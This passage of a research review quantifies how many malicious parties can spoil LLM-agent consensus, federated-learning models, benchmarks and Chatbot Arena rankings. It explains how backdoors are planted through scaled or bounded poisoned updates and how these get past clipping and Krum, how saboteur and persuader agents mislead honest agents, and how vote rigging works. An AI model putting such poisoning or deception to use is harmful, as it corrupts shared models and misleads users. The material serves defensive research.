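If five honest workers send 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and two faulty ones each send 100, the average is 30. Krum instead adds up each update's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours and picks an update with the lowest total. The totals are between 0.06 and 0.14 for the honest updates and about 19,000 for the faulty ones, so the server picks an honest value.

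Krum requires N > 2m + 2 (n > 2f + 2 in the usual notation). A false update has at most m − 1 other false updates near it, so under this condition at least two of its neighbours must be honest. Krum can therefore select a false update only if it is close to honest ones, which limits the harm it can do.

The condition allows 3 faulty workers out of 10 and 48 out of 100. In large groups, this exceeds the generals' one-third limit because a trusted server sees every update and a worker can't give different members conflicting information. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) applies a similar idea to written answers. Its rule picks the response closest in meaning to a sufficiently large subset of the others, and it relies on most agents being honest.

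### Experiments with language-model agents

The Byzantine bound applies to members who follow a suitable procedure exactly. Language-model agents in free discussion don't, and they can fail to agree even when all of them are honest. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of Qwen3 models could settle on a number that one of them had initially proposed. With no bad agents, 41.6% of runs succeeded, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

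They then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate, although a proper procedure would have tolerated three. The malicious agents rarely got the group to accept a bad number. Most failed runs reached the limit of 50 rounds without agreement. Since the number of honest agents stayed at eight, the number and share of malicious agents rose together.

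Other groups have tolerated far more faulty agents than the bound allows. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven agents with up to six malicious members still solved school mathematics problems correctly under most communication structures. This doesn't contradict the theory, because an agent can check a sum for itself, while a lieutenant has no independent way to learn what the commander told somebody else.

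*TodyComm* (2026) tested a method that learns which agents should communicate. With 60% of agents under attack, accuracy stayed roughly stable as the group grew from 6 to 20 agents, although the number of bad agents rose from about 4 to 12. When the experimenters instead added bad agents to a fixed number of reliable ones, accuracy fell. In that system, the share of bad agents seems to predict accuracy better than their number does.

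At least three studies did the opposite and varied the size of the group with one bad agent. None of them found that extra honest members reliably diluted its influence:

- **Factual discussion.** Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had one agent keep repeating a false answer. It left 45.6% of honest agents believing the answer when it talked to one partner, and 39.3% when it talked to nine. The difference was not statistically significant, although the attacker's share of the messages had fallen from a half to a tenth.
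- **Agreeing on a number.** Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an agent to prevent agreement. With three honest agents, it cut the rate of agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%. It remained effective against four to eight honest agents, with no steady trend.
- **Programming.** In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), accuracy under a covert attack fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. The attacker may not have caused all of that fall, since larger groups can also do worse without one.

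The average for the factual discussions hides large differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer 83.3% of the time when alone with the attacker, but 45.9% of the time in a group of ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse in the group, ending with the false answer 70.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% alone.

The dilution is weak partly because honest agents pass the false answer on. Huang and colleagues found that, in a group of ten with three attackers, an honest agent had a 9% chance of adopting the false answer in a given round if no other honest agent had done so, and a 66% chance if five or more had. The number of agents arguing for the false answer therefore grows during the discussion, so the initial value of m understates it.

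The first attacker also tends to do the most damage. One attacker in a group of ten agents left 44.8% of the honest agents with the false answer across the full set of questions, and three attackers left 60.5%. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) measured how far an agent's opinion moved when it faced zero to six opponents. In six of the eleven small models tested, the first opponent had a larger effect than any later one.

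Comparisons between group sizes can also mislead if the definition of success changes. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted a targeted attack on a pair as successful only if both agents gave the attacker's answer, but required only a majority in larger groups. In pairs, the success rate ranged from 7.6% to 98.6% depending on the second agent's model.

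The harm a bad agent does also depends on which agents it can reach. The attacker that Ju and colleagues trained did the most harm when it could message every honest agent, less when it could message two, and none when it had a single contact at the edge of the network.

In a chain, where each agent works on the previous one's output, a single saboteur can spoil every later agent's work. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* that malicious instructions lowered such a chain's performance on programming problems by up to 53.7 percentage points. Adding one agent at the end to correct the code reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Weighting agents by their record can also help. With one to four adversaries, the method in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) kept accuracy near 31%, while simpler ways of combining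 answers never exceeded 24%.

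## How many malicious clients can federated learning tolerate?

If the server simply averages what clients send, one malicious client can plant a backdoor in a single round, no matter how many honest clients there are. If the server limits the size of each contribution, the threat depends mostly on the share of clients that are malicious and on how much honest data contradicts them. Attackers who control a realistic share of clients can then do little damage to the model's overall accuracy, but they can still plant backdoors on rare inputs with 1% of clients or fewer.

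### One round of training

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on people's phones or inside separate organisations. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, describe a typical round:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model for several steps on its own data and sends back the change in its parameters, called an update.
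3. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and applies the result to the model.

A malicious client can follow this procedure with bad data (data poisoning) or send any update it likes (model poisoning). The server never sees the data, and some systems use encryption to hide individual updates from it too.

### How often malicious clients take part

Suppose a network has N = 1,000,000 clients and the server samples n = 100 of them in each of T = 1,000 rounds. If m clients are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one is about 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ. Over the whole run, the server selects malicious clients nT × m/N times on average.

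| Malicious clients (m) | Share | Rounds with at least one | Expected selections | Chance that any is ever selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 100 | almost 100% |

The server selects only about 0.5% of clients more than once, but with 1,000 malicious clients, it selects one of them about every ten rounds. This frequency matters because honest training tends to weaken a backdoor between attacks.

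If the network grows to ten million clients and the sample stays at 100, the server selects one of the same 1,000 malicious clients about 10 times instead of 100. Growth therefore protects the model, unlike in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, where the model was trained on every poisoned document however large the dataset was. If the server instead sampled a fixed fraction of the network, the number of malicious selections would depend only on m. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement for phones as a constant sample of perhaps 100 to 1,000, even with ten million users or more.

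### Medians and trimmed means

A server can replace the average with a rule that resists extreme values. The coordinate median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Both can fail completely if more than half of the sampled clients are malicious.

At these shares, malicious clients practically never form a majority in a sample of 100. Ten malicious clients are too few to fill 51 places. With 1,000, the chance of a majority at any point in the run is less than 1 in 10¹²⁰, and even two are sampled together in only about five of 1,000 rounds. One false value among 100 can move a median only about as far as the next honest value, and a trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest values removes any single extreme. The attacker can still cause a small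 shift in about 95 of the 1,000 rounds.

Small samples are riskier. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server samples five, malicious clients form a majority in 5.8% of rounds. Allouah and colleagues derived a sample size that avoids this. Let q be the malicious share of the network, a the largest share that the server can tolerate in one round, and p the desired probability of staying within that limit in all T rounds. It is enough to sample

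ln(T/(1 − p)) / D clients, where D = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

If 20% of clients are malicious (q = 20%), sampling 55 clients per round keeps malicious clients in the minority in all 1,000 rounds with 99% probability. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, except that the server never needs to sample more clients than exist.

### One large update, or many small ones

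In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker needs little participation when the server averages updates without limiting their size. Averaging 100 updates divides each one by 100, so a malicious client can multiply its update by 100 to cancel the division. When the model has nearly finished training, honest updates are small and mostly cancel out, so the attacker's model replaces the shared one, which is called model replacement.

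*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports attacks on an image classifier with 100 clients, 10 per round, and a word predictor with 83,293 clients, 100 per round. A single scaled update immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then gradually declined. For word prediction, an attacker who controlled 8 of about 80,000 clients (0.01%) achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds, although the server would select one of those 8 clients only about once in that time. Data poisoning needed far more clients to do as well, though the paper gives 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

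Sun and colleagues questioned how serious the threat was. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, 30 per round, and let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack. The attack became weaker when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. The server could also defend against it by clipping updates, which means shrinking any update longer than a set limit to that limit. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, since 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 5 was too loose unless the server also added a little random noise.

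Clipping changes which quantity matters. Each malicious update can now move the average by at most M/n, so the most that malicious clients can be expected to contribute over the whole run is

(nT × m/N) × (M/n) = TM × m/N

The sample size n cancels, leaving the malicious share. With M = 3, a malicious share of 0.1% and 1,000 rounds, the total is 3, the same amount a full sample of 100 clients could contribute in one round. Without clipping, selecting a malicious client once may be enough, so a larger sample helps the attacker by making that selection more likely.

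Malicious clients can succeed with little total influence on the model if honest clients' updates do little to counteract it. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, planted backdoors on rare inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. These attacks worked on image, handwriting and text tasks with 0.5–1% of clients malicious. Attackers who kept their updates within the server's limits got past all the defences tested, including clipping. Less frequent attacks took longer but still succeeded if training continued long enough.

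The attacks weakened in all five tasks when honest clients also held the rare inputs with correct labels, but remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of these examples.

Clipping also works less well on some text tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that, even with clipping, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments had success rates of 60–70%.

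### What share of clients is realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argued that researchers had exaggerated the threat by assuming far too many malicious clients. It studied attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. Earlier work on these attacks had typically used 50 to 100 clients, 20–50% of them malicious. But Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker who controlled 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

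They proposed limits of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, since model poisoning requires breaking into each device. These limits assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts (Sybil attacks) by other means. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. At their estimate of about US$25 per device, buying that many would cost about $2.5 million, not including the cost of running them undetected.

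They found that, within these limits, clipping, trimmed means and a version of Krum that averages several selected updates all kept the loss of accuracy to 1 percentage point or less. Losses mostly stayed below 1 point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Clipping did about as well as the rules that need more computation. Consistent with the calculation above, the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference, except when attackers sent huge updates to a server that used plain averaging.

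Shejwalkar and colleagues have weaker evidence that plain averaging is also safe. Their paper's introduction reports that model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its results section puts the loss at about 2 points. They also scored each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model that trained well and was then ruined by a malicious client would still score well.

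They tested only attacks on overall accuracy, so their results don't refute the backdoor studies. Such an attack has to outweigh honest updates on ordinary inputs, which nearly all clients help train the model to handle, while a backdoor has to outweigh only the honest data that bears on its trigger.

Researchers still run experiments with large shares of malicious clients. *XFED* (2026) tested 10,000 clients, 100 per round, with 20% of them malicious. At that share, a round contains 20 attackers on average and has about a one in five billion chance of containing none, although the paper remarks that some rounds may contain few or none. The test therefore provides little evidence about a phone network in which most rounds contain no attacker.

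The proposed limits also don't suit a group of hospitals or banks. Such groups have at most about 100 members, all of which take part in every round, so sampling gives no protection. In a group of ten, one malicious member is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in these groups because the members have contracts with one another and professionally maintained systems.

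### Why differences between honest clients help an attacker

Even when malicious clients are a small minority, a server may not be able to distinguish them from honest clients with unusual data. Suppose ten clients each report a number, at most one of them is malicious, and the server wants the average of the honest reports. Nine report 0 and one reports 10. If the client that reported 10 is malicious, the right answer is 0. If it is honest and one of the others is malicious, the right answer is 10/9, or about 1.1. Whatever the server answers, it will be wrong by at least 0.55 in one of these cases. More rounds won't help if the clients keep sending the same reports.

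If the server knew that all honest clients had the same data, it could discard the odd report without any error. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar pair of indistinguishable cases to prove that some error is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues give an upper limit on the error that remains after unlimited training, which is proportional to

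(malicious share tolerated per round) × (σ²/K + ζ²)

Here σ² measures the random noise in each client's training steps, K is the number of steps a client takes per round, and ζ² measures how much honest clients differ. Taking more steps reduces the part of the error due to noise but not the part due to differences between honest clients. The error thus depends on the share of clients that are malicious, and it is present even when that share is well below the point at which the rule breaks down.

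Differences between honest clients can also lower the breakdown point. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that it falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the disagreement between honest clients grows as the average gradient grows. The limit is a third of the clients when B = 1 and a sixth when B = 2.

Rules that reject unusual updates can exclude honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave mislabelled images of Southwest planes to an attacker and correctly labelled ones to ten honest clients. Krum, one such rule, never selected an update from any of the eleven. This blocked the attack but also excluded the data that could have corrected it.

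Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, compared defences under common conditions, with 10% of clients malicious. In one kind of attack, malicious clients sent subtly poisoned updates whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. In the other, they sent scaled updates in only one round. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed image pattern, the average success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack were:

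| How the server combined updates | Photographs, repeated | Photographs, scaled | Handwriting, repeated | Handwriting, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| Coordinate median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Clipping and trimmed means stopped the scaled updates but not the repeated ones, which looked much like honest updates. A malicious majority can't explain the failure against repeated updates, because the photograph test sampled 10 of 100 clients per round and the chance of a malicious majority in any of the 300 rounds was below 1%. Krum failed against scaled updates to the photograph classifier because the malicious updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did.

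How long the backdoor lasted also depended on how the server combined updates. With averaging, the success rate of the repeated attack on the photograph classifier stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended. It stayed above 50% for only 6 rounds with the median and 20 with the trimmed mean. An attacker facing either of those rules would have to return much more often to keep the backdoor working.

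### How much bad data the clients hold

The number of malicious clients can be a poor guide when clients hold different data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, had ten clients train the last layer of a model that recognises sketches. Malicious clients either relabelled all their circles as doughnuts or added a trigger to 20% of their training sketches and labelled those as doughnuts. The server averaged the updates:

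| Malicious clients | Share of circles relabelled | Circles misread as doughnuts | Share of all sketches with trigger | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Five malicious clients achieved nothing by relabelling circles, but a different group of three had some success because it held most of the circles. The honest clients' circles contradict the false labels, so the outcome depends on the share of circles that are mislabelled. No honest sketch contradicts the backdoor's trigger, and the backdoor worked to some extent with at least 90% of the data clean, lowering ordinary accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The total amount of data never changed, so these single runs can't show whether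 the backdoor depended on the number of triggered sketches or on their share.

Perifanis and Pavlidis also tried a defence called FLTrust, in which the server computes its own update from clean examples and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. With 1,000 clean sketches, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 31.3% to 4.0% when half the clients were malicious, but it barely helped when all of them were. Dao and colleagues left such defences out of their threat model because a server that holds clean user data undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. A developer who has already trained the model centrally may already have suitable data.

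### Poison spread across honest clients

An attack can succeed even with no malicious clients. Organisations that fine-tune a language model together may each use public or crowdsourced data that an outsider has poisoned. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, using ten honest clients and two 7-billion-parameter models. The attack success rate exceeded 70% when 2% of every client's data was poisoned, and was about 95% when 6% or more was poisoned. *ProtegoFed* (2026), which also used ten clients, reports that backdoor behaviour began at about 2% and became pronounced at around 10%.

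Poison seems to be more effective when it is spread evenly across clients. Zhao and colleagues also tested poisoning only some clients, with 10% of each affected client's data poisoned. With one affected client, or 1% of all the data, the success rate was below 1%. With four affected clients, or 4% of all the data, it was just over 60%, which was still lower than when 2% was spread evenly. This may be because clean clients pull the average back towards normal behaviour in every round, whereas evenly spread poison affects every update.

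Neither study reports adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, so the 2% figure could also be stated as a count. *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored, and the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found in ordinary fine-tuning may or may not apply there.

Zhao and colleagues found that Krum and a second filter kept attack success rates near zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Once most clients had poisoned data, every defence they tested became much less effective. These defences filter out updates that differ from the majority, so poisoned updates don't stand out when most clients have a small amount of the same poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clients screen their own data before training, since the server can't inspect it.

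## How many leaked test items or dishonest votes can spoil an evaluation?

Leaked test questions inflate a score in proportion to the share of the test that leaked. How much a model gains on each leaked question depends on how many copies of it were in the training data, but training on enough fresh data afterwards can erase the gain. A ranking depends on the gaps between neighbouring models, which can be tiny. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model led a well-known chatbot ranking.

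### The share of questions that leaked

Contamination means that a model's training data contain test questions or their answers. Suppose a model would answer a share a of the test correctly without any leak, a share c of the questions leaked, and the model answers a share a′ of those correctly. Its score then rises by

c(a′ − a)

If 25 of 500 questions leaked, c is 5%. With a = 60% and a′ = 100%, the score rises by 2 percentage points. The standard error, or typical chance variation in a score based on 500 questions, is 2.2 points, so nobody could detect this leak from the score alone.

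Unlike chance variation, a leak always pushes the score up. If a test had 50,000 questions and 5% had leaked, the inflation would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be only 0.2. With 5,000 questions and still only 25 leaked, the inflation would fall to 0.2 points. Lengthening a test therefore reduces the inflation only if the added questions are less likely to have leaked.

On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points. If two questions leak and a is again 60%, the average inflation is 2.7 points. The actual gain depends on whether the model would have answered those two correctly anyway. There is a 36% chance that the model gains nothing, a 48% chance that it gains 3.3 points and a 16% chance that it gains 6.7.

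Large leaks happen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in the published training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. Olmo 3's developers had used the test to report the model's ability, and have since corrected the error.

A model may still answer some leaked questions incorrectly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six entire tests. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the model trained on the tests scored 40.0% and the other scored 21.7%. Based on the averages, leaking 5% of the questions would add about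 0.5 points to a model's score, compared with 2.9 points if it answered every leaked question correctly.

### How many copies a model needs to see

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how the gain on leaked questions depends on the number of copies. They trained models from scratch and scattered questions from seven multiple-choice tests through the data, repeating some of them 4 times, some 12 times and some 144 times. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison. When the amount of data followed the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the leaked questions had these advantages in accuracy:

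| Model size | Accuracy on unleaked questions | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 5.9 points | 14.7 points | 54.2 points |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 points | 25.2 points | 50.8 points |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 points | 32.1 points | 46.9 points |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 points | 30.3 points | 43.3 points |

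The largest model had about 13 times as much training data as the smallest, yet it gained more from 4 or 12 copies of a leaked test question. The gain from 144 copies shrank only because every model already answered about 96% of those questions correctly.

Bordt and colleagues then varied model size and data separately. With the data fixed at 7 billion tokens, 4 copies raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of data and produced no detectable gain at fifteen times that amount. Larger models memorise more from the same copies, but training on more data makes them retain less, and the two effects roughly offset each other under the Chinchilla rule.

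Multiple-choice tests are easy to contaminate because a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead studied MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require complete written solutions. They put up to 3,162 copies of it into the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Up to 10 copies barely changed the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped close to their maximum. The test contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies would be roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest's, which is more than an accidental leak is likely to add.

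The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero. Making the models' word choices more random also removed most of the gain, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. With 1,000 copies, the added randomness cut scores by as much as a factor of 40.

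### When a model forgets the test

To find out how long the effect of a leak lasts, Bordt and colleagues showed a 124-million-parameter model all the copies of the leaked questions early in training, then continued training on new, clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the Chinchilla amount for that model, it still did better on the leaked questions. After five times that amount, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions repeated 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when they instead kept reusing the same 100 million clean tokens.

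They repeated the test with OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Four copies of four tests raised its scores by an average of 17 points. Training on clean data for 13% of the remaining run removed 87% of that gain.

The smaller model forgot faster with stronger weight decay, but it also forgot with no weight decay. Bordt and colleagues used the weight decay and learning rates from large runs to estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end of training.

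Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found the same dilution in models with 8 billion parameters. They inserted identical sets of test questions, book passages and biographies into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, the model trained on the larger dataset memorised less in nearly every test. They conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the dataset, but the comparison doesn't establish that equal proportions always have equal effects.

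Timing also mattered. By the end of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten texts inserted only in the first quarter, but it had memorized texts inserted only in the last quarter more strongly than texts spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues had instead found that evenly spread copies had the strongest effect.

### Why leaked questions may fade faster than backdoors

Differences in the amount of training data account for much of the apparent conflict between these results and the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues pretrained their models on at most twice the Chinchilla amount of data. In the results above, 12 copies of a test question still gave a gain of 18 points at that amount. The gain disappeared only in much longer runs, and nobody has yet tried runs that long with 250 poisoned documents.

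The counts also refer to different things. All 250 poisoned documents taught the same behaviour, so they resemble 250 copies of a single question. Bordt and colleagues repeated each question at most 144 times, and the thousands of other leaked questions did little to help a model remember any given question.

New text may also interfere more with a memorised question than with a backdoor. Test questions consist of ordinary words, and new text keeps changing what the model has learned about them, whereas a trigger made of random characters almost never appears in clean text. Bordt and colleagues caution that models may forget random strings differently. The biographies in *Hubble* included e-mail addresses and random identifiers, and larger datasets diluted the memory of the biographies as well, but reciting an identifier may not be comparable to responding to a trigger.

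### Leaks that come back after clean training

A model may retain some of a leak even after its test scores stop showing it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies each of two tests, one of school mathematics and one of short programming tasks, into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped, then fell until the contaminated models did about as well as uncontaminated versions.

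They then gave both versions the same clean training, either fine-tuning on worked examples or reinforcement learning. The contaminated models moved ahead again, by more than 2 points in all but one comparison and by as much as 4. After fine-tuning, they led only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on related tests that had not leaked, so part of that gain may be real skill. The margins of error don't include variation between training runs, which matters for gaps this small.

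Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't always restore the effect of a leak. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, it made small models that had been trained on more than 10 copies of the test worse at predicting the test solutions, because they forgot what they had memorised faster than they learned to solve new problems.

### Leaked questions in different words

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for long runs of matching words, which misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. In Olmo 3's training data, they found at least one such example for 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these paraphrases.

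Researchers estimated that a typical MBPP question has about 4 paraphrases per 10,000 training examples. To test the effect of this rate, they took 250 reasoning puzzles from the MuSR test and wrote four paraphrases of each puzzle in one half. They mixed these 500 paraphrases with 9,500 clean examples and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. After ten passes through the data, these models outscored cleanly trained ones by 13–17 points on the paraphrased half and by 10–11 points on the other half.

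The formula c(a′ − a) misses the second of those gains, because it assumes that a leak leaves the other questions unaffected. If u is the accuracy on unleaked questions after the leak, the full inflation is

c(a′ − a) + (1 − c)(u − a)

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 13.2 points on the paraphrased half of the test and 9.9 on the other half. Its score on the whole test therefore rose by about 11.6 points, but the original formula accounts for only 6.6 of them. An auditor who compared leaked with unleaked questions would see a difference of about 3.3 points and badly underestimate the problem.

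This spillover doesn't happen with every test or training method. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases barely helped. Wei and colleagues found that models pretrained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, could not answer the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked solutions from a stronger model, which may have taught a method for solving MuSR puzzles as well as particular answers. One of their three results, for Olmo 3, is also weaker than it looks because part of the gap came from the clean model getting worse.

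### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the gap between two models' scores sets the odds that one beats the other. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing as few as two votes from a historical set, or 0.003% of the votes, changed the leader. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

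Checking every possible pair of votes would mean recalculating the ranking about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead used a shortcut from statistics:

1. They calculate the scores from all the votes and start with the closest pair of models, one above the cut-off and one below.
2. For each vote, they estimate how much its removal would change the gap between the two.
3. They remove the votes that most favour the higher model.
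4. They recalculate all the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, they move on to the next closest pair.

The last step means every reversal they report is real. But the estimates can miss a smaller set of votes that would reverse the ranking, so a ranking that passes the check could still be fragile.

The search tends to select surprising results, because a vote affects a model's score roughly in proportion to how unexpected it is. If a model has a 95% chance of beating an opponent, a loss lowers its score with a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one version of GPT-4 to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, that version overtook another version of GPT-4. The two versions were almost tied, so the change of leader is weak evidence of which was better.

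The same search gave very different results for other rankings:

| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
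| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

More data did not make a ranking harder to change. The basketball ranking had the most data but changed after only 17 removals, while the ranking from the much smaller MT-bench took 92. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench did well because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, whereas the public arenas accept any user's prompts and opinions. But MT-bench compared only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely, so a wider gap between the top models could also explain the result.

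### Chosen votes and random votes

Careless votes affect a result far less than votes added or removed deliberately to change it. In the earlier example, where 520 people prefer one chatbot and 480 the other, an attacker can reverse the result by adding 41 votes for the loser. If 100 people instead vote at random, the chance of a reversal is less than one in 10,000, because most of their votes cancel. Even 1,600 random votes would reverse the result only about 15% of the time. The number of chosen votes needed to reverse a result grows in proportion to the gap, while the number of random votes needed for a given chance of reversal grows with the square of the gap.

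Huang and colleagues cite a case study of Chatbot Arena in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. That 10% is thousands of times the share of votes that Huang and colleagues had to remove to change which model ranked first. Random votes shrink all the gaps between models by a similar proportion, so they mainly reorder models that were already close.

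More votes protect a ranking from dishonest ones when voters prefer one model, because its lead then grows in proportion to the number of votes. If the models are equally good, the lead is due to chance and typically grows only as the square root of that number. With 1,000 votes, the lead would be around 32, and switching 17 votes (1.7%) would reverse it. With a million votes, the lead would be around 1,000, and switching about 500 (0.05%) would be enough.

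### Adding dishonest votes

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who adds votes to promote one model. The simulation used about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models, and no votes were cast on the live site. The paper reports that a few hundred dishonest votes can improve a model's rank, and that 20,000 raised the promoted model by about ten places. In several of the tests that model started in 92nd place, so these figures don't show how many votes it would take to reach the top.

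An attacker who voted only when the model they wanted to promote appeared would need more than 10,000 interactions to raise it one place, since each model takes part in only about 1% of comparisons. Votes on other pairs can also help, because the Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another. For example, a vote against the model ranked one place higher lowers its score.

Honest votes cast during the attack barely diluted it. Casting 100,000 of them lowered the promoted model's rank by about one place. But the simulation started with about 1.5 million votes, so the additional 100,000 increased the honest total by only 7%.

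Min and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the problem in September 2024 and also tested defences. Suspending users who kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack, but discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record still left gains of six or seven places. Discarding these votes would also remove honest ones, making it harder for a model that had improved to rise.

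*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simulation in which changing Arena's ranking took roughly a thousand votes. Arena's developers worked with the research team on further protection. The site already limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and another test to tell people from programs. These measures don't change how many votes an attacker needs, but they make each vote harder to cast.

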